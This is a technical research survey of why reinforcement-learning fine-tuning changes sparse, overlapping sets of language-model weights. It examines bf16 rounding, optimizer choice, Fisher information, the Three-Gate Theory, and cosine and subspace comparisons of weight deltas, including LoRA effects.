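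Weight decay can leave a small common trace in these deltas because AdamW shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, in the same direction in every run. At a typical decay setting of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, this moves a weight of 0.02 by about 8 × 10⁻⁷ over 400 steps, which is small compared with a random walk of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Over thousands of steps, the decay grows relative to the random walk because it accumulates steadily while noise partly cancels. Setting weight decay to zero, as Miahi and Belilovsky did, avoids the problem.

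### How the optimizer shapes the updated set

Changing only the optimizer shows how much it affects which weights change. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and four optimizers. RMSProp is roughly Adam without momentum, the running average of gradients. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, with answers of up to 8,000 tokens.

| Optimizer | Momentum | Step size scaled for each weight | Weights changed | Average score |
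|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | Yes | 8.7% | 69.5 |
| RMSProp | No | Yes | 13.5% | 71.1 |
| SGD with momentum | Yes | No | 0.01% | 67.3 |
| SGD | No | No | 0.01% | 70.0 |

Scaling each weight's step greatly increases the number of weights that change, while momentum makes little difference. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the scaling enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise hide. They found the same pattern in Llama models, on programming tasks, with PPO and in a longer run of 500 steps. They report that SGD changed 0.02% to 0.46% of weights across their experiments, slightly above the rounded figure for Qwen3-8B.

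In Qwen3-8B, SGD changed so few weights that they could include at most 0.2% of those AdamW changed, yet the two models scored about equally well. RL can therefore succeed without changing most of the weights AdamW changed, and a large overlap between two AdamW runs may partly reflect their shared optimizer.

The study reports how many weights each optimizer changed, but not whether the small SGD set lies inside the larger AdamW set. If it does, both optimizers may tend to change the same weights, with AdamW also changing many others. If AdamW changed only about 8.7% of the SGD set, the overlap would match what chance predicts and would not suggest that the optimizers tend to change the same weights.

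SGD also needs a different baseline. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) points out that weight size alone can't predict rounding under SGD, because the size of a step depends on the gradient. A simulation would need the base weights and a realistic gradient size for each one.

Those sizes may be predictable before training. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, used the diagonal Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own answers are to each weight. It is the average squared rate at which an answer's log-probability changes with the weight, and it doesn't depend on any reward. They prove that

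|expected gradient of a weight| ≤ typical size of the training signal × √(Fisher information of the weight)

In RL, the training signal is an answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. A weight with low Fisher information therefore has a small expected gradient, whichever answers earn high rewards. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest gradients, compared with 1% for a random set of the same size.

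Runs on different tasks could thus have large gradients at the same weights because of the base model alone. Grouping weights by Fisher information, as with size, would give another baseline. This baseline should matter most for SGD, because Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size. Fisher information depends on the prompts, so the calculation should use the same prompts as the RL run.

### When a baseline removes too much

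A strict baseline can also hide a real effect. Suppose RL improves a model mainly by adjusting small weights. Two runs would then overlap partly because both adjust small weights, and matching the baseline on weight size would remove that overlap along with the overlap caused by rounding. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the runs had nothing meaningful in common.

Small weights may be good ones to train. *Super-Tuning* (2026) describes two earlier methods that rely on weight size. One chooses which weights to train from their size in the pretrained model alone, and the other favours small weights with large gradients. However, in *What Should We Freeze?*, freezing weights chosen by size preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning did, but not clearly more than freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights.

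Weight deltas in 32 bits can help separate the two explanations. If small and large weights move equally far before rounding, the excess of small weights in the bf16 mask comes from rounding. If small weights move further even in 32 bits, the optimizer or the gradients cause the difference, and a baseline matched on weight size removes a real effect of training. Comparing with SFT can then show whether that effect is specific to RL.

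The same caution applies to rows, columns and Fisher information. If RL acts through particular attention heads, a baseline that preserves row totals can hide that effect. Reporting the overlap against every baseline is therefore better than choosing only the strictest one. The drop in excess overlap from one baseline to the next shows how much of the overlap each feature could explain, but not whether that feature caused it.

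### Reading the outcomes

The readings below assume that the runs have similar densities, and that the differences are large compared with the variation between pairs of runs.

| Outcome | Reading |
|---|---|
| Overlap equals the per-matrix baseline | The runs may favour the same layers or types of matrix, but there is no sign that they favour the same weights within them. |
| Overlap exceeds the per-matrix baseline but equals the one that preserves rows and columns | The runs favour the same rows and columns, with no further agreement on individual weights. |
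| Overlap equals the baseline matched on weight size | Weight size could explain the agreement, through rounding or through a real preference for small weights. |
| Overlap equals that of the shuffled deltas | The base weights and rounding are enough to produce it. |
| Overlap is high in bf16 but at the uniform baseline among the largest 32-bit changes | Rounding produced the overlap. |
| RL overlaps with SFT on outside answers as much as with RL | The agreement comes from the base model and the training setup, and isn't specific to RL. |
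| RL overlaps with SFT on the model's own answers, but not with SFT on outside answers, as much as with RL | Training on the model's own text is the likely cause. |
| RL with real rewards overlaps with shuffled-reward RL as much as with another real-reward run | The agreement doesn't depend on which answers the reward favours. |
| Overlap between AdamW runs is high, but SGD changes other weights and performs as well | The shared set depends on the optimizer, and the task can be learned without it. |
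| Overlap between real-reward runs exceeds every baseline and control | The reward influences which weights change, in a way that recurs across runs. |

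## Testing whether the structure of the pretrained weights steers the changes

Rounding could produce much of the overlap between RL runs, but Zhu and colleagues argue that the deeper cause is the structure of the pretrained weights. In their explanation, which they call the Three-Gate Theory, this structure directs updates towards some parts of a matrix and away from others, so runs with different data and algorithms change the same weights.

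### The three gates

The first gate, the KL anchor, limits how much the model's behaviour changes in one step. In on-policy RL, the model trains on answers it has just written, so an update shifts probability among those answers instead of pulling the model towards text from another source. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this shift as the average of log(new probability / old probability) over answers from the new model, and it is zero if nothing changed. Zhu and colleagues prove that the divergence caused by a small step is, to a close approximation, no larger than the divergence between the model's current answers and the same answers reweighted by reward.

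This argument doesn't depend on an explicit KL penalty, because GRPO's limit on changes in token probability also keeps the divergence small. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* (2026), a forum post, notes that papers disagree on whether the penalty matters. Mukherjee and colleagues found almost the same sparsity with and without it, but this is compatible with the KL anchor because both runs took small steps.

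The second gate, model geometry, is meant to explain where the changes go. A pretrained matrix has some directions, called its principal directions, with much larger gains than the rest. Zhu and colleagues argue that changing these would disturb the model's output most, so a step with limited KL divergence mainly changes other directions.

The third gate, precision, is the bf16 rounding that Miahi and Belilovsky measured. Zhu and colleagues say this rounding makes an existing preference look like sparsity. They reject rounding as the sole cause of the sparsity because their training software accumulates updates in 32 bits.

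### What the bounds prove

For a small change Δ to the weights, the KL divergence is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F describes how sharply the model's answer probabilities respond to a change in each direction, and Zhu and colleagues call this sensitivity curvature. If the divergence is at most K and the curvature is at least μ in every direction the update uses, then

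length of Δ ≤ √(2K / μ)

The same formula holds for a single matrix, with its own budget and curvature. The formula limits the size of an update, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the KL anchor "does not specify where the update lands".

Suppose a model has two directions, with curvatures of 100 and 0.01, and a KL budget of 0.005. The budget allows a move of 0.01 along the steep direction or 1 along the flat one. An optimizer can move 100 times further along the flat direction, but the budget doesn't force it to. If the gradient points along the steep direction, a small enough step that way also stays within the budget. A small enough SFT step does too, so the formula alone doesn't distinguish RL from SFT.

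To connect size with geometry, Zhu and colleagues use Wedin's theorem, which limits how far a matrix's leading directions can rotate. If γ is the gap between the k-th and the (k+1)-th largest gains of the base matrix, they write the limit on the largest angle θ between the old and new leading k directions as

sin θ ≤ (largest gain of ΔW) / γ

This form of the formula can fail when training changes the order of the gains. If a matrix has gains of 1 and 0.9, and training changes them by −0.06 and +0.06, they become 0.94 and 0.96. The formula allows a rotation of at most 37°, but the leading direction turns by 90° because the gains have swapped order. Subtracting the largest gain of ΔW from the gap γ in the denominator corrects the formula, provided that this gain is smaller than γ.

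The repaired bound still depends only on the size of the update. In a matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, an update could add 0.9 to either the 10, which is the most important weight, or the 1, which is a minor one. Both updates have the same size, leave the singular vectors unrotated, and satisfy the bound. Wedin's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect RL to change the minor weight rather than the important one.

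The bound places no limit on many of the directions. A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02 has gains up to about 2.6, and neighbouring gains differ by 0.0006 on average. If 400 steps of random movement shift each weight by about 2 × 10⁻⁵, the largest gain of ΔW is about 0.0026, four times the average gap. Trained matrices have wider gaps between their largest gains, so the bound is more useful for the corresponding directions.

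The theory's central claim, that geometry steers the updates, therefore rests on the experiments.

### Small rotations and stable gains

Zhu and colleagues compared RL and SFT in three sets of Qwen-based checkpoints, including a pair trained separately from Qwen3-14B-Base that reached similar scores in mathematics. They measured how far the leading directions had rotated and the spectral drift, which is the norm of the change in the gains divided by the norm of the original gains. RL produced small rotations and almost no drift, while SFT produced much more of both. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* puts the rotations at roughly 5° for RL and 50° for SFT. The pattern also held for six RL-trained agents and for two models trained with DPO and a related method, SimPO.

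Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, repeated these measurements on Qwen3-8B and added on-policy distillation.

| | SFT | On-policy distillation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged in bf16 | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation in a representative layer | Above 10° | About 1° | Below 0.5° |
| Spectral drift, order of magnitude | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
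| Peak learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Training steps | About 5,000 | About 300 | About 1,000 |
| Starting checkpoint | Qwen3-8B-Base | The SFT model | The SFT model |

The comparison with SFT is confounded because SFT used ten times the peak learning rate, several times as many steps and a different starting point. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a further reason to match learning rates. It derives that, for LoRA, a higher learning rate shrinks the difference between SFT and RL in how much the adapter's own directions rotate.

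The comparison between distillation and RLVR is better controlled, since both used the same starting checkpoint, learning rate and prompts. Distillation changed about twice as many weights in fewer steps, and its total change was substantially larger. The ordering in the table could therefore reflect the size of the change alone. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also suggests that RL changes are small, because it found that a linear approximation around the base model reproduces RL-trained models well but fails for SFT-trained ones.

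A test for steering has to compare the change RL makes with a random change of the same size. A small change to an n × n matrix can go in n² independent directions, and only n of them alter the gains. The part of a random change that alters the gains therefore has about 1/n of the change's squared size, or 1/√n of its size. For a matrix 1,536 wide, the width of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, that is about 2.6%.

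*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Three-Gate Theory by the same lead author, made this comparison. After more than 3,000 RL updates to that model, the change in its gains was 3% of the length of the total weight change. The paper also divided the squared size of the gain-altering part by its value for a random change, so a ratio of 1 means that training altered the gains no more than a random change would. The average ratio for each type of matrix was between 1.02 and 1.35 for RL, and between 89 and 1,364 for the SFT stage before it.

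RL therefore altered the gains about as much as a random change of the same size would have, and SFT was the unusual case. In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the small drift in the gains isn't evidence of a strong tendency to preserve them. The pretrained structure could still steer the changes in other ways, because a change can leave the gains unchanged and still favour some directions.

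Qi and colleagues found less difference between SFT and RL. In 12 post-training chains, the cosine between the lists of gains before and after training was always above 0.9999, for both methods. But uniform scaling doesn't affect a cosine, and the larger changes they saw were close to a uniform scaling of all the gains. Such scaling does affect spectral drift, so both results can be right.

### Principal weights and small weights

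To test where individual changes fall, Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a substitute for curvature, which requires too much computation for models that write long answers. They found these weights by reconstructing each base matrix from its leading directions and marking the largest entries of the reconstruction. Earlier work had shown that disturbing principal weights sharply reduces a model's reasoning performance. Zhu and colleagues also marked the weights closest to zero in the base matrix itself.

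For each group, they computed the share of RL's changed weights that were in it. If RL changed weights at random, this share would equal the group's share of all the weights. The share was lower than that for principal weights and higher for small weights.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the excess among small weights to rounding, and the figures from Shen and colleagues support this explanation. The next table shows how many changed weights belonged to the smallest 30%. The last column repeats the rough calculation for unrelated random movements. It assumes that the base weights are normally distributed and that the movements are just large enough to change the same share of weights.

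| Training | Weights changed | Changes among the smallest 30% | Random movement and rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.7% | 31.9% | 32% |
| On-policy distillation | 46.3% | 53.6% | 54% |
| RLVR | 27.8% | 73.5% | 76% |

The agreement is close for all three methods, so these figures give no sign that RL prefers small weights for any reason other than rounding. (Shen and colleagues' appendix gives the group size as 50%, but that can't apply here. SFT changed so many weights that half of the matrix would have to contain at least 46% of the changes.)

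Rounding could also make RL appear to avoid principal weights. An entry that is large in the reconstruction tends to be large in the base matrix too, and large weights need larger movements before their stored values change. In Shen and colleagues' RLVR run, about 68% of the smallest 30% of weights changed, compared with about 11% of the rest. If principal weights made up 30% of a matrix and only a fifth of them were among its smallest 30% of weights, they would contain about 24% of the changes instead of 30%, even if the matrix's structure did not steer the changes.

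Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by removing the small weights from the principal group, and the overlap dropped further. Rounding alone would also cause that drop. In the same example, the remaining principal weights make up 24% of the matrix but contain only about 9% of the changes, because removing the small weights removes those that change most easily. A better control would compare principal weights with other weights of the same size, or use 32-bit deltas. Hu and colleagues found that nearly every 32-bit weight moved at every step, so if RL avoids principal weights, it can only do so by moving them by smaller amounts.

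### Single steps that enter the principal directions

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GCPO*, looked at individual steps of RL instead of the total change, and at directions instead of entries. They split each step into a part that avoids the base matrix's k leading input and output directions and a part that touches them on at least one side. For an m × n matrix, a random step would have the following share of its squared size in the part that touches them:

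chance overlap = 1 − (1 − k/m)(1 − k/n)

On average, 93.8% of the squared size lay outside the leading directions in Qwen3-8B and 97.7% in GLM4-9B. Yang and colleagues read this as agreeing with earlier findings that RL works outside the principal directions, but high percentages are expected by chance because almost all of the available space is outside them. With k = 8, which they used in training, the overlap expected by chance is 0.4% in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and 1% in the narrower key and value matrices. If they used the same k for the measurement, the average overlap of 6.2% in Qwen3-8B was several times chance. It would be below chance in the square matrices only if k were about 130 or more.

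The average also hides brief spikes in overlap. In the runs that Yang and colleagues show, repeated or sustained spikes often came before a fall in validation accuracy. They call this link correlational, so they also altered the update at step 150 of a GRPO run on tool use. They enlarged the part of the update in the leading directions while keeping each layer's total update size fixed. Accuracy fell from 56.9% as that part grew, and rose when they removed it. Adding a random subspace of the same size did much less harm.

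This is good evidence that changes in the leading directions can damage a model, but it doesn't show that the pretrained weights prevent RL from making such changes. The spikes suggest that RL sometimes makes them.

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with MiLoRA, a form of LoRA that starts training in a matrix's weakest directions. The updates soon returned to the principal directions. The paper attributes this to gradients that align with those directions and to a starting adapter too small to counteract them. It still holds that RLVR naturally tends to learn outside the principal directions. But if the gradients align with the principal directions, something else must keep full-parameter updates away from them.

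### Rotating and permuting the attention heads

In their most direct test, Zhu and colleagues changed the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what it computes, and then trained the model with RL.

One intervention rotates the value and output matrices. A rotation R mixes the numbers that each head's value matrix produces, and the output matrix undoes the mixing:

new V = RᵀV, new O = OR, so new O × new V = ORRᵀV = OV

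The other intervention reorders the attention heads consistently across Q, K, V and O. Several query heads in this model share one key head and one value head, so each group moves together.

Zhu and colleagues rotated layers 20 and 25 and also permuted layer 20. They compared the weights changed in an ordinary run with those changed in a second ordinary run and in a run from the altered model. Overlap with the altered run fell to the random level in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others. They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry is the source of the bias.

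Almost any cause would produce the fall in overlap after permutation. Suppose a layer has heads A, B, C and D in that order, and every RL run changes only head A. If the altered model stores them as B, C, D and A, RL still changes head A, which is now fourth. A comparison at fixed positions then finds no overlap, although both runs changed the same head. This would happen whether RL changes head A because of its geometry, its role in the task or its many small weights. The fall in overlap rules out only the idea that changes depend on where a weight sits in the array.

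Rotation has the same problem and adds another, because it changes the size of each weight. For example, rotating two weights of 0.02 by 45° gives 0.028 and 0. The two weights were equally hard to change before the rotation, but afterwards almost any update changes the stored value of the second. So if rounding determines which weights change, the changes will appear in new positions.

Both interventions change the coordinate system in which bf16 stores the weights and Adam scales the steps, but they preserve the geometry that the theory relies on. Rotating or reordering the rows of V leaves its gains and the gaps between them unchanged, and its principal directions and the curvature turn with the coordinates.

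### The missing test

A better test would use the same permuted model but reverse the permutation before comparing. The researcher would do two ordinary runs with different seeds and a third run from the permuted model. After training, they would put the heads of the third run and its base model back in their original order, then compute the third run's overlap with the ordinary runs. The overlap between the two ordinary runs shows how high that overlap could reasonably be.

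| What the changes depend on | Permuted run at fixed positions | Permuted run after reversal | Rotated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the array | As high as between ordinary runs | Near chance | As high as between ordinary runs |
| Weight size, through rounding | Near chance | As high as between ordinary runs | Changes fall on the small weights of the rotated matrix |
| Pretrained directions | Near chance | As high as between ordinary runs | The 32-bit delta, rotated back, favours the same directions |

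If reversing the permutation restores the overlap, the published drop in overlap came from relabelling the heads. If it doesn't, all three explanations become doubtful, and the code would be the first thing to check. Reversal can't distinguish rounding from geometry, because permuting the heads moves both their weight sizes and their pretrained directions.

Rotation can help separate them, but only with the 32-bit deltas. A bf16 mask records only which entries changed, so it can't be rotated back. Adam complicates the comparison because it scales each weight's update separately, so rotating the coordinates can change how training proceeds. Plain SGD avoids this problem. With the same sampled answers and exact arithmetic, a rotated SGD run would produce the original delta, rotated.

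Rescaling the weights would test the role of rounding more directly. Multiplying a head's value matrix (V) by 4 and dividing the matching part of its output matrix (O) by 4 leaves the model's function unchanged, and bf16 can represent both results exactly. Adam's steps stay about the same size, but the gaps between neighboring bf16 values become four times larger in V and four times smaller in O. If rounding selects which weights change, fewer should change in V and more in O. If the KL limit instead determines how far weights move, the movements should scale with the gaps, and the share of weights that change in each matrix should stay the same. In V, for example, the KL's curvature falls by a factor of 16, which allows movements four times as long.

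### Training on the model's own distribution

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the changes are sparse because a model needs little change to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability, whether that text comes from RL, from SFT on its own answers, or from preference pairs it was already trained on in SFT. Their explanation does not refer to the geometry of the weights.

| Model | Training | Close to the model's own text | Weights unchanged |
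|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own filtered answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RAFT++, which repeats such SFT in rounds | Yes | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO after SFT | Yes | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | No | 6.8% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | DPO | No | 7.7% |

SFT and DPO each appear on both sides of the divide, so the choice of algorithm can't explain the figures. But the rows come from different projects, and their learning rates and numbers of steps may also differ.

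Under Adam, training on outside text should move the weights further than training on the model's own answers. When a model samples answers from its own distribution, the gradient of their log-probability averages to zero, because raising the probability of some answers must lower that of others. Filtering or rewarding the answers adds a consistent direction, but much of each gradient is still noise that cancels over many steps. Gradients from outside text do not cancel in this way.

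Distillation shows that the source of the training text isn't the only factor. Shen and colleagues' distilled model was trained on its own answers, as the RLVR model was, but distillation changed about twice as many weights in a third of the steps. A teacher's feedback on every token probably pushes the weights more consistently than one reward for a whole answer. The optimizer matters too. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, SGD changed far fewer weights than AdamW, and neither the KL bound nor the closeness of the training text explains the difference.

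The own-distribution account predicts how many weights should change but not which ones. Rounding could determine which ones by selecting the small weights. If so, short movements and a shared base model would produce both sparsity and overlap. The Three-Gate Theory also requires RL's 32-bit movements to favour different weights from SFT's, even when both have the same total length. A direct test would save the master weights from matched RL and SFT runs and compare them at the point where their deltas are equally long.

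## Comparing the directions and subspaces of the changes

Update masks don't record the sign of a change, so two runs whose masks overlap heavily can still change the weights in unrelated directions. To check, we have to compare the signs of the changes, measure the cosine between the deltas, and compare the deltas' subspaces.

### Sign agreement and cosine

Sign agreement, written a, is the share of the weights changed by both runs that moved the same way in both. It should be about 50% if the directions are unrelated. If the runs changed equally many weights, all by the same amount, then

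cosine = overlap × (2a − 1)

Each weight that moved in the same direction in both runs adds one unit to the sum of products, each weight that moved in opposite directions subtracts one, and a weight that only one run changed adds nothing. If the runs changed different numbers of weights, the geometric mean of the two overlaps replaces the overlap.

Mukherjee and colleagues found an overlap of 0.605 between the weights changed in two DPO runs with different seeds. That overlap is consistent with any cosine similarity between the two sets of changes from −0.605 to 0.605, depending on the signs of the changes.

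| Sign agreement | Cosine at an overlap of 0.605 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 51% | 0.01 |
| 55% | 0.06 |
| 60% | 0.12 |
| 75% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.605 |

Shared positions and nearly orthogonal deltas are therefore compatible, as long as the signs agree only slightly more often than a coin flip would.

Real changes vary in size, but a similar formula still holds exactly:

cosine = size similarity × (2a′ − 1)

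Size similarity is the cosine after removing every minus sign from both deltas, and a′ is the sign agreement when each weight counts in proportion to the product of the sizes of its two changes. Size similarity needs its own baseline because it is high even for unrelated deltas. If all the changes are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean zero, it is 0.64. Reporting both factors shows whether the cosine is low because the runs changed different weights or because they changed the same weights in different directions.

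### Judging a small cosine

Suppose the weight changes from two runs of a model with 1.5 billion weights have a cosine of 0.02. This is about 775 times larger than chance would typically produce, because two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, which is 0.000026 for d = 1.5 billion.

That baseline is too narrow because weights don't move independently. Each token's gradient for a matrix is the product of one output vector and one input vector, so it moves all the matrix's entries together in a single pattern. If two unrelated runs spread their changes evenly over the same n independent patterns, the cosine between their changes would typically be about 1/√n in size, or 0.02 for 2,500 patterns.

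*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. In models with 3 to 4 billion weights, the cosines between the two methods' deltas were about 0.0001. This is several times larger than 1/√d, so a cosine can be far outside the independent-noise baseline and still be negligible for most purposes. The cosines roughly match a prediction of √(r/d) if r, the number of directions that matter for the task, is about 100, but r is itself an estimate.

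Comparing several pairs of runs can help show whether the runs change the weights in the same direction or only use the same set of patterns. Unrelated runs that use the same patterns should have negative cosines as often as positive ones, while a shared direction makes the cosines positive. Four runs give six pairs, and all six cosines would be positive only about once in 64 times if the runs were unrelated. Runs with shuffled rewards are still needed to check whether consistently positive cosines are related to the task.

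The opposite mistake is to conclude from a cosine of 0.02 that the runs share nothing important. Suppose each delta consists of a part that both runs share and a part specific to the run, with all these parts at right angles and the two specific parts equally long. Then

cosine = |shared|² / (|shared|² + |specific|²)

The cosine therefore equals the shared part's squared length divided by the whole delta's. At a cosine of 0.02, the shared part makes up 2% of the squared length and is about 14% as long as the whole delta.

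Eight runs could test this model. Averaging deltas keeps the shared part and partly cancels the rest. If the cosine between single runs is 0.02, the cosine between the averages of two separate groups of four runs should be about 0.075.

The cosine also depends on the length of training. If the part of the change shared between runs grows in proportion to the number of steps and the part specific to each run grows like a random walk, a cosine of 0.02 after 400 steps becomes about 0.17 after 4,000. A low value may mean only that the runs were short, which is a reason to compute the cosine at several checkpoints.

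### How much depends on the signs

The shared part of a delta, with only 2% of its squared length, could still account for most of what a model learned. *What a Weight Update Buys* measures how much a small move along a delta changes the model's next-token predictions, and divides this by the effect of a random change of the same size. For the released RL stages of Olmo-3 and Tülu-3, the ratio was between 388 and 1,508. If the run-specific 98% behaved like random noise, it would contribute only about 1 to a ratio of several hundred, and the shared 2% would account for nearly all of it. But run-specific changes also come from real gradients, so they probably affect the predictions more than random noise does.

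The paper also shows that the positions and sizes of the changes matter little without their signs. One of its controls keeps the position and size of every change but randomizes its sign. The real RL deltas changed the predictions 264 to 1,226 times as much as these scrambled versions. The scrambled versions had only 1.1 to 2.0 times the effect of normal random noise with the same total size in each matrix. Part of this small difference could come from bf16 storage, which erases the smallest changes.

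So if two runs changed the same weights by the same amounts but with unrelated signs, they would share very little of what makes their updates effective. The measurement covers how strongly the predictions change on a fixed collection of web, chat, mathematics and code text, not how much the model improves. *What a Weight Update Buys* cites similar evidence about behaviour from a concurrent study, *One Bit in a Hundred*, in which randomizing the signs of a sparse edit removed its effect, while keeping the signs and giving every change the same size preserved it.

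### Public RL models at right angles

Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of public RL models trained on mathematics. DeepScaleR and RLinf-math share the base model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero share the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In both pairs, the cosine between the two deltas was close to zero in nearly every layer.

These results probably don't mean that the runs changed different weights. Training changed 22.6% and 29.1% of the weights in the two smaller models. If their masks had a correlation of about 0.35, like other pairs of RL runs, the term that replaces the overlap in the cosine formula would be about 0.52. A cosine of 0.05 would then require about 55% sign agreement.

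Rounding is also unlikely to be the main cause. In a simple model where the base weights and movements are normally distributed and the two runs' movements are weakly correlated, rounding to bf16 reduces the cosine by roughly 30%. That could turn 0.07 into 0.05, but it couldn't make strongly aligned deltas look orthogonal.

Wu and colleagues conclude that different RL models seek shortcuts at random, whereas SFT models converge along shared directions. The low cosines are consistent with that, but they would also occur if each pair shared a small, useful part and differed in a large amount of noise. The layer-by-layer comparison includes no pair of SFT models, so it doesn't establish the contrast with SFT. Each pair also differs in more than the seed, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement would remain between two runs of the same recipe.

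### Comparing subspaces

If two deltas have a low cosine, their strongest directions may still lie in the same subspace. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, uses a measure that summarizes all the principal angles in one number. Take the k leading directions of each delta, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, and write them as the columns of two matrices, U₁ and U₂. Then

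subspace overlap = (sum of the squared entries of U₁ᵀU₂) / k

The overlap between two k-dimensional subspaces can be measured as the average of cos²θ over their k principal angles. It is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. For two random subspaces in d dimensions, the expected overlap is k/d, so 16 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions give about 0.004. If the subspaces have different dimensions, the sum of cos²θ is divided by the smaller dimension, and the expected overlap for random subspaces is the larger dimension divided by d.

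Very different arrangements can have nearly the same average, so it is useful to report the angles as well. If two 16-dimensional subspaces share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal, their overlap is 1/16, or about 0.06. The overlap is almost the same if all 16 angles are about 75.5°, but then the subspaces share no direction.

The baseline for the smallest angle should also be below 90°, because this angle is between the best-matching directions in the two subspaces. For two random 16-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 83°. It is smaller for larger subspaces or narrower matrices.

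Input and output directions need separate comparisons. For the leading piece of each delta, with output direction u and input direction v,

cosine between the pieces = (u₁ · u₂) × (v₁ · v₂)

Two runs can have almost the same output direction and still have nearly orthogonal deltas, because a low similarity between their input directions makes the product of the two similarities small. The individual signs of u and v are arbitrary, since reversing both leaves the piece unchanged. If the two largest gains are nearly equal, the leading direction in one run may come second in the other, so comparing the top few directions together is safer than comparing only the first.

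In LoRA runs, it is tempting to compare the small matrices A and B directly. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) explains why this misleads. For any invertible matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

so many different pairs of matrices produce exactly the same delta. The subspaces that A and B span don't depend on R, so the paper compares those instead. It goes too far in treating modules with aligned subspaces as functionally aligned, because two deltas can use the same directions and connect them differently.

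### The random start of LoRA

LoRA's random starting matrix A can also make two runs look unrelated when both are trying to make the same change. If A barely moves from its start, plain gradient descent makes the delta proportional to

−GAᵀA

where G is the gradient for the full matrix. Multiplying by AᵀA keeps roughly the part of G that acts on the r input directions spanned by A's rows. Another seed gives another A, which keeps a different part of the same gradient. The expected cosine between the two deltas is then only about r divided by the matrix's input width. With rank 32 and a width of 2,560, as in Qwen3-4B, it is about 0.012, even though both runs received an identical gradient.

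The random A affects the input directions much more than the output directions. If one output direction dominates G, it will usually dominate both deltas.

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* found this pattern when comparing two seeds. The runs trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, not RL, using rank-32 LoRA on the attention matrices. The cosine between the two seeds' weight changes was 0.07 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.36 at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The leading output directions had an agreement of 0.99, but the leading input directions had only 0.07. The product of the two is 0.07, so the input-side disagreement is enough to explain the lower cosine. The paper attributes this disagreement to the random initialization of LoRA's A matrix and found that the two solutions were functionally equivalent.

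A higher learning rate moves A further from its starting point, which probably explains why the cosine rose. The difference in learning rate may also explain an apparent conflict with *LoRA*. *LoRA* trained GPT-3 with two seeds at rank 64 and compared the input directions in A. The two runs shared several leading directions in the query matrices and fewer in the value matrices, while two random matrices shared none. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴, four times the highest in the Qwen test and 400 times the lowest. The models, tasks and training lengths also differ, so this explanation needs a direct test.

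*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) gives an even clearer case of different weight changes with similar effects. It fine-tuned models to predict brain activity and found a cosine of 0.026 between the deltas of different seeds. But with a shared readout, the resulting changes in predictions had a correlation of 0.934 across seeds. This task is far from RL on language models, but the result shows that two LoRA deltas can be almost orthogonal and still compute nearly the same function.

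Giving every run the same starting A removes this problem, but all the deltas then begin in the same r input directions, so they overlap on the input side even without any effect of training. If A stays close to its start, the random baseline for k input directions is k/r instead of k/d, where d is the full input width. With k = 10, r = 32 and d = 2,560, the baseline is 0.31 instead of 0.004. Full-parameter training avoids both problems. If a researcher has only LoRA runs with different starting matrices, comparing the output directions is fairer than comparing the input directions.

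### Several losses on the same answers

The main experiment in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* measured how much the choice of loss affects the delta's direction. A stronger model wrote four answers to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and every offline method started from the same A and trained on data from this collection. RFT is SFT on the correct answers only. RIFT weights answers by their reward, and DFT weights each token by the probability the model gives it. Offline GRPO uses advantages computed from the fixed answers.

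| Compared with SFT | Cosine | Median smallest angle between output subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | 0.98 | 6.7° |
| RIFT | 0.97 | 8.2° |
| Offline GRPO | about 0.74 | 18.5° |
| DFT | 0.57 | 26.7° |
| DPO | about 0.06 | 54.6° |

SFT, RFT and RIFT made nearly the same change, but part of their agreement comes from their shared starting matrix. In the seed test, the changes from SFT and RFT had a cosine of 0.996 with the same seed. Changing only the seed under SFT lowered the cosine far more than changing the loss from SFT to RFT.

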